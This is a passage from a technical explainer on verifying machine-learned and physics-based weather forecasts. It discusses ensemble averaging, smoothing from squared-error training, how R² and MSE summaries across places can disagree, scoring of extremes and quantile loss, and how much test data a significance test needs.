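| Temperature, root mean squared error | 17.1% | 22.4% |
| Rainfall, CRPS | 22.0% | 32.2% |
| Temperature, CRPS | 25.6% | 34.0% |

Increasing the learned ensemble from four members to 90 lowered the root mean squared error of its mean by about 8 percent for rainfall and 6 percent for temperature. The ensemble-size formula predicts a 10 percent reduction for a reliable ensemble. But the learned members varied too little, with a spread of 0.80 times the error for rainfall and 0.70 times for temperature. With those values for the noise, the formula predicts reductions of about 7 and 5 percent, close to the actual ones.

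More members would help the physics-based model too. If FIMr1p1 were reliable, the mean of 90 members would have a root mean squared error about 10 percent lower than the mean of four. The 90-member learned system's advantage would then fall from 26 to about 17 percent for rainfall and from 22 to about 14 percent for temperature. These reduced figures are calculated and have not been tested, and producing the extra physics-based runs would take a lot of computing. The 26 and 22 percent figures are still relevant to a user who can get only four physics-based runs.

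Correcting bias accounts for some of the remaining improvement. Fahad and Singh report that removing the average error alone recovers "an appreciable share" of the temperature improvement, but they do not say how large that share is. The results therefore don't show how much of the temperature improvement comes from better prediction and how much from debiasing.

### Why training on squared error produces smooth forecasts

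Suppose a storm will drop 10 mm of rain on one of five counties, each equally likely, and leave the others dry. A forecaster could predict a realistic storm in one county or spread the rain evenly across all five.

| Forecast | Expected MSE (mm²) |
|---|---|
| 10 mm in one county chosen at random, 0 mm elsewhere | 32 |
| 0 mm everywhere | 20 |
| Average of 24 random realistic forecasts | 16.7 |
| 2 mm everywhere | 16 |

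The even forecast of 2 mm everywhere has the lowest expected MSE, even though that outcome cannot happen. The realistic forecast usually has errors in two places, where it predicts rain that doesn't fall and where it misses the real storm. Its expected MSE is exactly double that of the even forecast. Similarly, the MSE of a single ensemble member approaches twice that of the ensemble mean as the ensemble grows.

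A model trained to minimise squared error learns to leave out details it cannot predict, so even a single run behaves like the mean of a large ensemble. If a tenth of the variance is predictable, the standard deviation of the model's ideal forecasts is only about a third of that of the outcomes. Where monthly temperature has a standard deviation of 2 °C, such forecasts would almost always stay within 1.3 °C of normal, while the temperature itself would be outside that range about half the time.

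Weyn and colleagues say this smoothing lets models "game" scores such as root mean squared error. That criticism is fair if someone presents a smooth map as realistic weather, or claims a model is better because its output beats a single physics-based run. But the smooth forecast is the right one for users who want the best estimate of a monthly average. If they also want to know the chance of an unusually hot or wet month, they need an ensemble or explicit probabilities.

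How much a learned weather model smooths its forecasts depends on how far ahead it is trained to predict. The random forest and U-Net in the US study are trained directly on monthly averages, so minimizing squared error makes them average over whatever they cannot predict about the month. A model that moves forward in short steps may be trained over only a few steps, while most of the weather is still predictable. Weyn and colleagues limited the final stages of training to forecasts of 24 hours or less, partly to prevent excessive smoothing. A single run of such a model may therefore keep much of its noise at week 4.

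Training on the whole forecast distribution is another way to reduce smoothing. Some newer models, including GenCast, also add random noise as they run so that their members differ. Averaging the members produces the smooth forecast, and the separate members remain available.

### One learned run against a member or the mean

A smooth learned forecast has an unfair advantage over a single physics-based member, just as an ensemble mean does over a learned run that still contains noise. If a tenth of the variance is predictable, one reliable member has a correlation of 0.10 with outcomes, while the mean of nine members has a correlation of 0.22. Both come from the same model, so the difference comes only from averaging.

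*Evaluation of medium range machine learning models for sub-seasonal prediction*, by researchers at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, compares GraphCast and FourCastNetV2, two neural models built for ordinary weather forecasts, with both a single member and the nine-member mean of the Bureau's physics-based system, ACCESS-S2. The researchers ran each neural model once from each start date and compared the systems on 456 forecasts from 1981 to 2018.

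In week 1, the learned models had slightly higher correlations than ACCESS-S2 for wind, temperature and pressure, and GraphCast also did for rainfall. By weeks 3 and 4, the learned models were about as good as a single ACCESS-S2 member, but the ensemble mean was better than either. Without the ensemble mean as a baseline, the learned models would have looked competitive at four weeks. The single-member comparison is still useful because it shows how much of their gap to the mean could come from averaging.

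The long test overlaps with the learned models' training years, so it probably overstates their skill. The researchers therefore repeated it on 60 forecasts from January 2022 to June 2024, using a newer physics-based model called GC5. The general pattern was the same, though the sample was small.

These results suggest that the learned runs still contained a lot of noise at weeks 3 and 4, so averaging several of them might help considerably. The test cannot confirm this because neither learned model produced an ensemble. Averaging adds little if each run is already smooth or if the members are nearly identical. For example, GC5's ensemble mean was not much better than its members for the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of tropical cloud and rain that moves east over 30 to 60 days. The researchers think this may be because GC5's starting states, designed for weather forecasts, produced too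 little variation in the tropics.

A smoothed forecast can also be too strong in places. GraphCast was trained on squared error, but after two weeks its Madden–Julian Oscillation was too strong, as was the associated rainfall in week 3. The researchers suggest that blurring may remove small-scale noise and leave the large pattern exaggerated. Measuring a model's amplitude is therefore better than assuming from its training that it is too weak.

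Bias affected the learned models as well. The researchers could remove each model's constant errors only in the long test. The short test had too few years, so they measured all anomalies from the observed climatology. In that test, GraphCast did much worse on the Madden–Julian Oscillation relative to the other models, apparently because of its large wind biases near Indonesia. A comparison that debiases only the physics-based model can therefore underrate a learned one.

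## Why can the mean, the median and the worst places disagree?

A score for a whole country combines errors from many months and places, and researchers can combine them in different ways. In the US study, climatology does better than the ensemble mean on rainfall by one of the five summaries and worse by the other four.

### Averaging the ratios or dividing the averages

Suppose a forecaster covers two places, one with variable weather and one with steady weather.

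| Place | Variance of outcomes | Forecaster's MSE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 0.20 |
| B | 1 | 1.5 | −0.50 |

The mean of the two R-squared scores is −0.15. If a researcher instead adds up the errors and the variances before dividing, the pooled score is 1 − 9.5/11, or 0.14. For the same forecasts and outcomes, the forecaster is worse than the test-period average by the mean score but better by the pooled score.

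The pooled score is also an average of the local scores, but it weights each place by its variance:

pooled R² = Σ (variance × R²) / Σ variance

Place A gets ten elevenths of the weight because its weather varies ten times as much. The pooled score is higher than the plain mean whenever a forecaster tends to score better in the more variable places.

For US rainfall, the ensemble mean has a lower mean MSE than climatology (2.19 compared with 2.33) but a worse mean R-squared (−0.08 compared with −0.06). At each place, the difference between two forecasters' R-squared scores is the difference between their MSEs divided by the local variance, so the same difference in MSE affects mean R-squared more where rainfall varies little. The two averages can disagree like this only if the ensemble mean tends to reduce error where rainfall varies a lot and to add error, relative to the local variance,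 where it varies little.

Bias could produce this pattern, because nobody had debiased the ensemble mean. If its forecasts are 0.3 mm a day too wet everywhere, the bias adds 0.09 mm² to the MSE at each place. That lowers R-squared by 0.45 at a dry place with a variance of 0.2 mm², but by 0.02 at a wet place with a variance of 5 mm².

Both summaries are legitimate, because they measure different things. The pooled score measures how much squared error a forecaster removes over the whole region, and mean R-squared measures how well it does at a place picked at random, relative to how much the weather there varies. WMO asks forecast centres for both pooled scores and scores at each grid point, and warns that the pooled scores do not necessarily reflect skill in any smaller area.

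### How a minority of places can sink the mean

For temperature, the US ensemble mean has a mean R-squared of −0.47 and a median of 0.08. R-squared cannot rise above 1 but has no lower limit, so one very bad place can lower the mean by more than any good place can raise it. If nine places score 0.10 and a tenth scores −6, the median is 0.10 and the mean is −0.51.

The published median R-squared is 0.08 and the mean is −0.47. Places above the median have an average of at least 0.08, so those below it must average −1.02 or lower.

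Pooling would not have helped the ensemble mean much. The variance of US monthly temperature in the test period was about 3.8 °C², which gives it a pooled R-squared of about −0.45. Its errors in the places where it did badly were therefore large in degrees as well as relative to the local variance.

Orlova and colleagues examined three regions more closely, and the table gives the mean R-squared in each. The "bias removed" column shows the ensemble mean's test score after they subtracted its average error, which they estimated from the same test data.

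| Region | Ensemble mean, validation | Ensemble mean, test | Ensemble mean, test, bias removed | Linear regression, test | Random forest, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.36 | −1.55 | −0.20 | −1.29 | −0.33 |
| Florida | 0.34 | −0.87 | −0.28 | −0.56 | 0.11 |
| Wisconsin | 0.36 | 0.39 | – | 0.51 | 0.47 |

The ensemble mean did about equally well in all three regions during validation, so a user in Texas could not have predicted its later failure there from those scores. Most of that failure came from bias, which no forecaster could have corrected in advance. Linear regression did slightly better than the random forest in Wisconsin but much worse in Texas and Florida. Differences like these help explain the forest's higher national mean, 0.16 compared with 0.05.

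Maps can hide how bad the worst places are. The colour scale on the study's R-squared maps stops at −1, so a place that scores −1 looks the same as one that scores −10.

The same asymmetry affects averages over dates. In He and colleagues' comparison over the western United States, the models with the very negative scores also scored close to 1 on some dates, while the more cautious learned models had much lower best scores. A mean over dates favours the cautious models, even if a user would value the occasional excellent forecast.

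### What the median leaves out

The median R-squared describes a typical place. Very low scores hardly affect it, even when they occur at many places, as long as those places are fewer than half of the total. For example, a forecaster that scores 0.10 at 51 percent of places and −5 at the rest has a median of 0.10.

Comparing two medians also doesn't show which forecaster is better at most places:

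| Forecaster | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The first forecaster has the higher median, but the second is better at two of the three places. Researchers have to compare two forecasters place by place to find out how often one beats the other.

With the NASA ensemble, Orlova and colleagues found that the learned stack's rainfall forecasts had a positive R-squared over more of the country than any other method's. Yet climatology had the better median, −0.02 compared with the stack's −0.06. Climatology is a constant forecast, so its R-squared cannot be positive anywhere, and counting positive scores automatically puts it last. A fairer count would be the share of places where the stack had a lower MSE than climatology.

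### Does one model give up typical places to protect the worst ones?

The US rainfall results seem to show a trade-off between the U-Net and the random forest. With the CFSv2 ensemble, their mean MSEs on the test months are almost equal, at 2.18 and 2.17. The U-Net has the lower median (1.44 compared with 1.48), so it did slightly better at a typical place, but the forest has the lower 90th percentile (4.45 compared with 4.62), so it had smaller errors at the worst places.

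Someone who wanted to avoid large errors might choose the forest on this evidence. But the pattern changes in the study's other results, which give the rainfall MSE in mm²:

| Data | U-Net: mean | Median | 90th percentile | Forest: mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFSv2, validation | 1.83 | 1.34 | 3.94 | 1.89 | 1.36 | 4.08 |
| CFSv2, test | 2.18 | 1.44 | 4.62 | 2.17 | 1.48 | 4.45 |
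| NASA, test | 2.11 | 1.56 | 4.25 | 2.17 | 1.55 | 4.44 |

On the validation months, the U-Net beat the forest on all three measures. With the NASA ensemble, the trade-off reversed, with the forest having a very slightly lower median and the U-Net a lower 90th percentile. The CFSv2 test result is therefore weak evidence that either model is safer in general. On the CFSv2 test months, the learned stack beat both models on all three measures, so there was no need to choose between them.

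### What the 90th percentile of MSE measures

About 327 of the 3,274 US places have an MSE above the 90th percentile. This percentile does not measure skill on extreme events such as heatwaves or floods. A forecaster could miss every heatwave and still have a low 90th percentile, because each place's MSE covers every test month, including ordinary ones.

Forecast accuracy also depends heavily on the weather. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide from an international working group, notes that forecasts may be more accurate simply because the weather is easier to forecast. He et al. found that the errors of all four of their learned models rose and fell with the size of the observed anomalies, which were generally larger inland than near the coast. This is partly arithmetic, because a forecast that stays close to normal has an error about as large as the anomaly.

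Dividing the 90th percentile by the median gives a rough idea of how much of the US tail error comes from the places and how much from the forecasters.

| Forecaster | Temperature: 90th percentile / median | Rainfall: 90th percentile / median |
|---|---|---|
| Climatology | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Ensemble mean | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Linear regression on members | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| U-Net | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Random forest | 1.5 | 3.0 |
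| Learned stack | 1.6 | 3.1 |

For rainfall, the ratio is close to 3 for every forecaster. Climatology's rainfall MSE nearly equals the local variance at most places, so its ratio mainly reflects how much more rainfall varies in some places than in others. The other forecasters' similar ratios suggest that the places in the tail are mostly those with variable rainfall.

For temperature, climatology and the raw ensemble mean have higher ratios than the models fitted to the observations. This fits the earlier evidence that both baselines had large local biases, so the temperature tail contains some information about the forecasters.

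A low percentile of R-squared across places is a fairer measure of local failure than a high MSE. Suppose an inland place has a variance of 9 °C² and an MSE of 7 °C², while a coastal place has a variance of 1 °C² and an MSE of 2 °C². The inland place has the larger error, but its R-squared is 0.22, so the forecast is still useful there. The coastal place has an R-squared of −1, so its residents would do better with the local average. The 10th percentile of R-squared would reflect failures like the coastal one.

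This measure can also be misleading where the weather hardly varies, because an error too small to matter can produce a very negative score. Researchers should therefore give the errors at the worst-scoring places in degrees or millimetres as well.

### A median over time is a different measure

The US study calculates the mean squared error (MSE) over time at each place, then takes the median across places. Predicting the mean of the possible outcomes gives the lowest MSE at each place, on average, and taking the median across places doesn't change that.

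Taking the median of the squared errors over time does change it. In an invented example, a week at a dry place brings either no rain or 10 mm. The chance of rain is 10 percent in half the weeks and 40 percent in the other half. An informed forecaster knows which kind of week is coming and predicts its mean rainfall, 1 mm or 4 mm.

| Forecast | MSE (mm²) | Mean absolute error (mm) | Median squared error (mm²) |
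|---|---|---|---|
| Informed: 1 mm or 4 mm | 16.5 | 3.3 | 16 |
| Always the average, 2.5 mm | 18.8 | 3.8 | 6.25 |
| Always 0 mm | 25.0 | 2.5 | 0 |

The median squared error ranks the forecasts in the opposite order from MSE. Three quarters of the weeks are dry, so a forecast of zero is exactly right in most weeks, and its median squared error is zero however large its errors are in the others. More generally, the constant forecast with the lowest median squared error is the midpoint of the narrowest range that contains half the outcomes. When more than half the outcomes are zero, that midpoint is zero.

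A forecast of zero also gives the lowest mean absolute error here, because forecasting the median outcome minimises that error. Even in the wetter weeks, the chance of rain is below one half, so the median is zero and the informed forecaster's extra knowledge does not improve the score.

In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) calls a score consistent for a quantity, such as the mean, if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting that quantity. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median.

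Gneiting demonstrated the problem by simulating a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process that generated the price and predicted its true mean each day, while a "pessimist" always predicted 0.05. The informed forecaster had the lower mean squared error, 5.07 compared with 7.61, but the pessimist had a slightly lower mean absolute error, 0.96 compared with 0.97. An equally informed forecaster who predicted the median instead had a mean absolute error of 0.86.

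Researchers can avoid such results by telling forecasters the score in advance, or by naming the quantity they want and choosing a score that is consistent for it. Weather researchers have mostly used squared error. Gneiting found it in 58 of the 63 papers in *Monthly Weather Review* in 2008 that reported such forecast scores. Squared error is a sensible choice for forecasts of the mean, but a model trained on it, like the regression models in the US study, is at a disadvantage if someone later scores it by absolute error, especially for skewed quantities such as rainfall.

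### Weights that depend on the outcome

A score can also stop being consistent if it gives some outcomes more weight than others. Gneiting proves that the best forecast is then the mean calculated after applying the same weights to the outcomes' probabilities, rather than the ordinary mean.

This can happen by accident when researchers calculate skill separately for each forecast and then average the results. For a single forecast, skill against climatology is one minus the squared error divided by the squared anomaly, so near-normal outcomes get very large weights. Suppose next month's anomaly is equally likely to be 1 °C or 4 °C. The mean is 2.5 °C, but the forecast with the best average skill is about 1.2 °C.

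Participants in a discussion of a subseasonal forecasting challenge on RenkuLab, a research platform, objected to a similar calculation. They argued that organisers should average the challenge's score for probability forecasts over many forecasts before comparing it with climatology's, because otherwise a few hugely negative values could dominate the result.

### Why not score only the extreme months?

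Comparing forecasters' errors only in the months that turned out hottest or wettest can make a bad forecaster look better than a perfect one. This gives extreme outcomes a weight of one and all others a weight of zero. The comparison seems natural because people often judge forecasters by whether they predicted a disaster.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows this with simulated outcomes that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A third of their variance is predictable. The ideal forecaster predicts all of the predictable part, and the "extremist" adds 2.5 to the ideal forecast every time.

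| Forecast | MSE, all cases | MSE, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Climatology (always 0) | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist (ideal + 2.5) | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but does best on the highest outcomes. This is because extreme outcomes usually combine a high predictable part with a lot of bad luck, which even an ideal forecaster cannot predict. When the outcome is 2, the ideal forecast averages only 0.67, while the extremist's averages 3.17, which is slightly closer.

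A forecaster with no information could do even better on this test by always predicting 2.06, the average of the highest 5 percent of outcomes. Its MSE would be about 0.14 on those cases but about 5.2 overall.

Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. After a disaster, honest forecasters look worse than those who always predict one. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that evaluating forecasts only after extreme events encourages exaggeration, because forecasters face no penalty when no such event occurs.

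Judging forecasts only by extreme outcomes is most misleading where predictability is weak, as it is in seasonal forecasting. If a tenth of the variance is predictable, an ideal forecast averages only 0.4 °C above normal for months that turn out 4 °C above normal. Someone who looked only at those months would conclude that the forecaster had badly underestimated the heat.

The results for the cold wave of early 2019 are less open to this objection, because He and colleagues did not select months by their weather. They compared the models in every month, and December 2018 to February 2019 was the only period when both physics-based models had higher map correlations than gradient boosting. But their measure gives credit for predicting cold everywhere, so a model that predicted widespread cold too often would also score well in a cold wave. The physical explanation for the models' success makes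 the result more credible than the correlations alone.

He and colleagues also found that learned models made most of their bad forecasts during extreme weather, and they suggest building separate models for those conditions. Separate models may help, but this finding is not strong evidence that they would, because even an ideal forecaster would have its largest errors in extreme months.

Grouping months by the forecast instead of the outcome avoids the problem. A researcher can select the months when a forecaster predicted unusual heat and check whether their average temperature matches the average forecast, as it should if the forecasts are calibrated.

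Lerch and colleagues also recommend scores that emphasise high values without discarding the other cases. These scores need a full probability forecast. One compares the forecast probabilities with the outcome only for thresholds above a chosen value. On this score, where lower is better, the ideal forecaster in the simulation got 0.018, climatology 0.019 and the extremist 0.575. This restores the correct order, although the ideal forecaster is only slightly ahead of climatology.

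### Quantile loss

Another solution is to ask for a different quantity. Instead of predicting the mean, a forecaster can predict the 90th percentile, the value that the coming month has only a 10 percent chance of exceeding. Quantile loss, also called pinball loss, is consistent for this target:

- If the outcome is above the forecast, the loss is 0.9 times the difference.
- If the outcome is below the forecast, the loss is 0.1 times the difference.

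For a forecast of 3 °C above normal, the loss is 1.8 if the outcome is 5 °C above normal and 0.2 if it is 1 °C above. A small increase in the forecast lowers the loss by 0.9 per degree when the outcome is higher than the forecast and raises it by 0.1 per degree when the outcome is lower. These effects balance when the outcome is nine times as likely to be below the forecast as above it, which means the forecast is the 90th percentile.

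The average loss includes every month, so exaggerating the forecasts can raise it substantially. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the ideal forecast of the 90th percentile would have an average loss of about 0.14, and the climatological 90th percentile about 0.18. Adding 2.5 to the ideal forecast would raise its loss to about 0.35.

Orlova and colleagues trained separate versions of their models on this loss. The table gives the mean, median and 90th percentile of the loss across places.

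| Forecaster | Temperature (°C): mean | Median | 90th percentile | Rainfall (mm): mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical 90th percentile | 0.589 | 0.435 | 0.980 | 0.304 | 0.278 | 0.504 |
| Ensemble's 90th percentile | 0.642 | 0.468 | 1.196 | 0.311 | 0.275 | 0.488 |
| Linear, members only | 0.336 | 0.286 | 0.488 | 0.310 | 0.266 | 0.505 |
| Linear, all features | 0.318 | 0.301 | 0.407 | 0.287 | 0.248 | 0.463 |
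| U-Net | 0.363 | 0.329 | 0.488 | 0.312 | 0.281 | 0.504 |
| Random forest | 0.320 | 0.307 | 0.384 | 0.282 | 0.257 | 0.453 |
| Learned stack | 0.287 | 0.285 | 0.344 | 0.282 | 0.256 | 0.457 |

For temperature, the linear model on the ensemble members and the learned stack have almost the same loss at a typical place, with medians of 0.286 and 0.285. The learned stack does better at the worst places, where its loss is 30 percent lower.

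For rainfall, the best forecaster depends on which summary of the errors is used. The linear model on all features has the lowest median error, the random forest has the lowest 90th percentile, and the random forest and the stack tie for the lowest mean.

The raw ensemble's 90th percentile has a higher mean loss than the historical 90th percentile for both variables, even though the ensemble mean has a lower MSE than climatology. A forecasting system can therefore improve on climatology for the average month without giving better warning of unusual ones.

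Much of the stack's improvement for temperature probably came from replacing an outdated or mismatched percentile. If monthly anomalies are normally distributed with a variance of 3.8 °C², a constant forecast of the test period's own 90th percentile would have a loss of about 0.34 °C. The historical percentile's loss is 0.589 °C and the stack's is 0.287 °C, so this constant would achieve roughly four fifths of the stack's improvement. It plays the same role as the test-period mean in R-squared, and nobody could have known it in advance. Gneiting and Resin describe R¹, the equivalent of R-squared for quantile forecasts, which uses this kind of reference.

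With the NASA ensemble, the stack's mean loss for temperature was 47 percent lower than the historical percentile's. For rainfall it was no lower, at 0.296 compared with 0.295.

### Which summaries to report together

| Summary | What it is good for | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Skill from pooled MSE | Total squared error removed across a region | Failures where the weather is steady |
| Mean R² | Performance relative to local variability, with every place counted equally | Whether a low score comes from many places or a few |
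| Median R² | Performance at a typical place | How bad the weaker half is |
| 10th percentile of R² | Local failure | Whether the errors are large enough to matter |
| Share of places where a forecaster beats a baseline | How widespread an improvement is | How large the improvement is |
| 90th percentile of MSE | The size of errors at the bad end, in physical units | Whether the forecaster or the weather is responsible |
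| Quantile loss | Forecasts of unusually high or low values | Whether the gain comes from prediction or an updated percentile |

Pooled skill, the median R-squared and the 10th percentile of R-squared make a good minimum set for forecasts of the mean. Researchers should add the share of places where the forecaster beats each baseline, because the other summaries do not give it. To make claims about extremes, they also need quantile loss or another score designed for extremes.

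A national summary is still a poor guide for someone who needs forecasts for one town or farm. They need the local score and MSE, so the most useful addition to any published summary is the full set of scores by place.

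## How much test data does a fair verdict need?

Orlova and colleagues scored about 383,000 forecasts from each forecaster, covering 3,274 places over 117 months. These provide much less evidence than 383,000 independent forecasts would, because neighbouring places have similar weather and the test period contains only nine complete winters.

### Why thousands of places are not thousands of tests

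A cold spell in Iowa usually reaches Illinois too, so a forecaster who misses it in one state will probably miss it in the other. Suppose the errors at L places have equal variances, and the average correlation between two places is ρ. Averaging over all the places then reduces chance variation only as much as averaging over this many independent places:

L / (1 + (L − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.05, 3,274 places provide about as much information as 20 independent ones. A finer grid would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent places can never exceed 1/ρ. The US grid also seems to be finer than the one-degree spacing stated in the paper. At one degree, the contiguous United States has only about 800 cells, so 3,274 cells imply a spacing of about half a degree, or roughly 50 km.

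Siegert, Bellprat and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Improvements in Forecast Correlation Skill*, show how a map of significance tests can mislead. They compared two versions of a seasonal temperature model at 6,964 land grid points, one started from realistic soil and snow conditions and the other from average conditions. The realistic version was significantly better at 443 points, or 6.4 percent, when chance alone should produce about 5 percent. If the points were independent, an excess that large would occur by chance about twice in ten million tries. But they estimated that the map was equivalent to only about 90 independent points, and with that few, 6.4 percent is compatible with chance.

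The standard errors in the US study have the same weakness. Orlova and colleagues divide the standard deviation of MSE across places by the square root of 3,274, which treats the 3,274 places as independent. They call two forecasters significantly different if their ranges of plus or minus one standard error do not overlap. For rainfall, the learned stack has an MSE of 2.07 ± 0.03 and the ensemble mean 2.19 ± 0.04, so the difference counts as significant. If the places carried only as much information as 100 independent ones, the standard errors would be 0.17 and 0.23 and the ranges would overlap. The researchers advise caution with these figures because the places are correlated.

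A user needs to know whether other months would have given the same result, and only the variation between months can show that. Even a corrected standard error across places would not measure this, because it treats the places as a sample from a larger set, and the study covered the whole country.

### One winter a year

A test of winter forecasts gains one case a year. To check whether a correlation r from n winters could be due to chance, researchers usually calculate

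t = r √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

and compare it with a standard table. With 21 winters, t must exceed 1.73 to pass a one-sided 5 percent test, which a worthless forecast would pass one time in 20. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37.

| Winters | Correlation needed to pass |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 |
| 21 | 0.37 |
| 30 | 0.31 |
| 40 | 0.26 |
| 60 | 0.21 |
| 120 | 0.15 |

The test assumes that winters are independent and the data are normally distributed. Rainfall often isn't normally distributed, and then a few years can decide the result. The textbook chapter *Seasonal and longer-range forecasts* (Mason, 2012) gives the example of January-to-March rainfall at Kalbarri in Western Australia. The correlation between the forecasts and the observed rainfall was 0.39 over 30 years, but 0.08 without the three wettest years, which accounted for more than half of the variance.

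### Did GenCast beat SEAS5 on the North Atlantic Oscillation?

Antonio and colleagues tested forecasts of the winter North Atlantic Oscillation, which they measured as the difference in air pressure between the Azores and Iceland. GenCast, with its sea-temperature anomalies held fixed from 1 November, had a correlation of 0.37 with the observed index, compared with 0.25 for ECMWF's SEAS5. Only GenCast's correlation was significant at the 5 percent level.

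GenCast barely passed. The paper refers to a 20-year period, but start dates from 2004 to 2024 give 21 winters. The threshold would have been 0.38 with 20 winters, or 0.43 with a two-sided test on 21 winters.

A significant result for one model and an insignificant result for the other do not establish that the models differ. The 95 percent confidence interval is roughly −0.07 to 0.69 for GenCast's correlation and −0.20 to 0.62 for SEAS5's, so either model could have the higher true correlation.

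We can check whether the difference of 0.12 could be due to chance with a test that Siegert and colleagues recommend, which allows for the correlation between the two forecasts. Antonio and colleagues used it for their maps of temperature and pressure, but for the oscillation they report only a separate test for each model, and they do not give the correlation between the two models' forecasts. If that correlation was 0.5, the test statistic is 0.55, far below the 1.73 needed for significance, and the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about −0.30 to 0.54. The difference would be significant only if the correlation were about 0.95, which is unlikely for two such different models with so little skill.

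More winters would help, but the comparison needs a great many. Siegert and colleagues estimate that researchers need about 120 winters for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in correlation from 0.1 to 0.4 for this oscillation. A similar calculation for a rise from 0.25 to 0.37 gives about 380 winters if the two forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and about 700 if they are uncorrelated. Siegert and colleagues suggest hindcasts of about 40 years as a general target, but that is far too short to settle this comparison.

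### Testing the difference in squared error

Two forecasters who predict the same months tend to have the same bad months. A paired test takes advantage of this by working with the difference in their squared errors:

d = squared error of forecaster A − squared error of forecaster B

For a map, d is the difference between the two forecasters' squared errors for that month, each averaged over all places, so each month gives one value of d regardless of the number of grid cells. If the two forecasters' monthly averages have equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, the variance of d is a tenth of what it would be if they were uncorrelated, so a paired test needs only a tenth as many months.

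Many studies have ignored the pairing. *Comparing Forecast Skill* (2014) shows that the familiar tests are then biased towards finding no difference, and that the bias is substantial for typical seasonal forecasts. DelSole, one of its authors, warned in a talk that researchers may have missed some real model improvements because of it.

The Diebold–Mariano test, from economics, divides the average of d by its standard error, which has to account for correlation between neighbouring months. If d has a correlation of 0.3 from one month to the next, and the correlation decays geometrically at longer lags, 117 months are equivalent to about 63 independent ones. *A new approach to testing forecast predictive accuracy* applied the test to weather forecasts at eight stations in Utah and found that even the test's basic version was better than tests that ignore these correlations.

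A block bootstrap needs no formula for the standard error. The researcher draws whole years at random from the test period, with replacement, until the sample has as many years as the original, and calculates the average of d. Repeating this thousands of times gives a range of plausible averages. Each draw keeps a year's months and maps together, which preserves the correlations within that year. But the method also needs a reasonable number of blocks, and the US study had only about ten.

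ECMWF used a simpler bootstrap for its learned model AIFS-SUBS that resampled single forecast dates. The dates in its main test were about six days apart, while a Madden–Julian Oscillation lasts 30 to 60 days, so several forecasts often cover the same event. Treating them as independent probably makes the intervals too narrow. The researchers also caution that their test period contained few independent such events.

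### How many seasons does a small gain need?

Suppose a forecaster predicts the winter temperature at one place, the data are normally distributed, and the forecasts already have the right size. If the forecaster's true skill against climatology is S, the difference in squared error has a mean of S and a variance of 4S − 2S², in units of the outcomes' variance. For an 80 percent chance of passing a one-sided 5 percent test, the number of winters needed is about

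6.2 × (4/S − 2)

| True skill | True correlation | Winters to show a correlation above zero | Winters to show a lower MSE than climatology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 123 | 482 |
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 61 | 235 |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 30 | 111 |
| 0.30 | 0.55 | 19 | 70 |

Showing that a forecast beats climatology takes about four times as many winters as showing that it contains information. An unbiased forecast beats climatology only if its correlation with the observations exceeds half its amplitude ratio, which is its standard deviation divided by that of the observations. When the forecast has the right amplitude, this ratio equals the true correlation, so the threshold is half the true correlation. The true correlation is then half as far from the threshold as it is from zero, and detecting half the difference takes about four times the sample.

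Scoring a whole map reduces the number of winters needed, but by a much smaller factor than the number of cells. If a region is equivalent to 20 independent places with equal skill, confirming a skill of 0.10 takes about 12 winters instead of 235.

The same formula works for comparing two forecasters if the better one uses all the information in the other. For rainfall, the learned stack's MSE was about 4 percent lower than that of the stack of simple baselines. Detecting a gain of that size takes more than 600 independent cases. With 117 months, the US map would have to provide as much information as five or six independent locations. That is plausible, although the skewness of rainfall would raise the number needed. The gain may well be real, but the study does not report a paired test of it.

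### Counting wins

A sign test records only which of two forecasters, A or B, was closer each time. If the two are equally good and the cases are independent, the number of wins for either one behaves like the number of heads in a series of fair coin flips. DelSole and Tippett's *Forecast Comparison Based on Random Walks* (2016) plots the count as a line that goes up one step when A wins and down one step when B wins. After N forecasts, a distance of more than about 2√N from the start is significant at the 5 percent level. To reach that level, a forecaster needs at least 16 wins in 21 winters, or about 70 in 117 months.

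The graph also shows when one forecaster started to beat another. DelSole and Tippett compared models' forecasts of sea temperature in the tropical Pacific after removing each model's average error for 1982–1998. CFSv2, the model behind the US study, started losing to the others around 1999. Earlier researchers had traced the problem to new satellite data that entered the system in late 1998. The US study's training period spans this break, so its models may have learned to correct two somewhat different sets of CFSv2 errors. The Pacific comparison doesn't show how much the break affects forecasts over the United States.

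The sign test makes no assumption about the distribution of errors, which is useful for rainfall, but it ignores how large the wins and losses are. In the earlier example of a dry place, a constant forecast of 0 mm beats one of 2.5 mm in three weeks out of four, so it would easily pass a sign test despite its higher MSE.

### The sign test in the US study

Orlova and colleagues used a sign test to compare two versions of their learned stack, one that took all the ensemble members as inputs and one that took only the ensemble mean. At each place, they counted the months in which the version with all the members was closer to the outcome. The test did not compare either version with climatology or the raw ensemble mean.

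With 3,274 places, some will show many wins by luck. The researchers therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent significance level by the number of tests. The threshold is 0.05/3,274, or about 0.000015, and a place needs 82 wins in 117 months to reach it. The smallest probabilities in the study were far below this threshold, corresponding to 92 wins for rainfall and 109 for temperature.

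The correction is valid even though the places are correlated, but the correlation makes it stricter than necessary. Passing it shows only that the full version wins more often in at least one place. The researchers make the broader claim that the full version significantly outperforms the other. The stack's 9 percent lower MSE across the country is better evidence for that claim, but they report no paired test of that difference.

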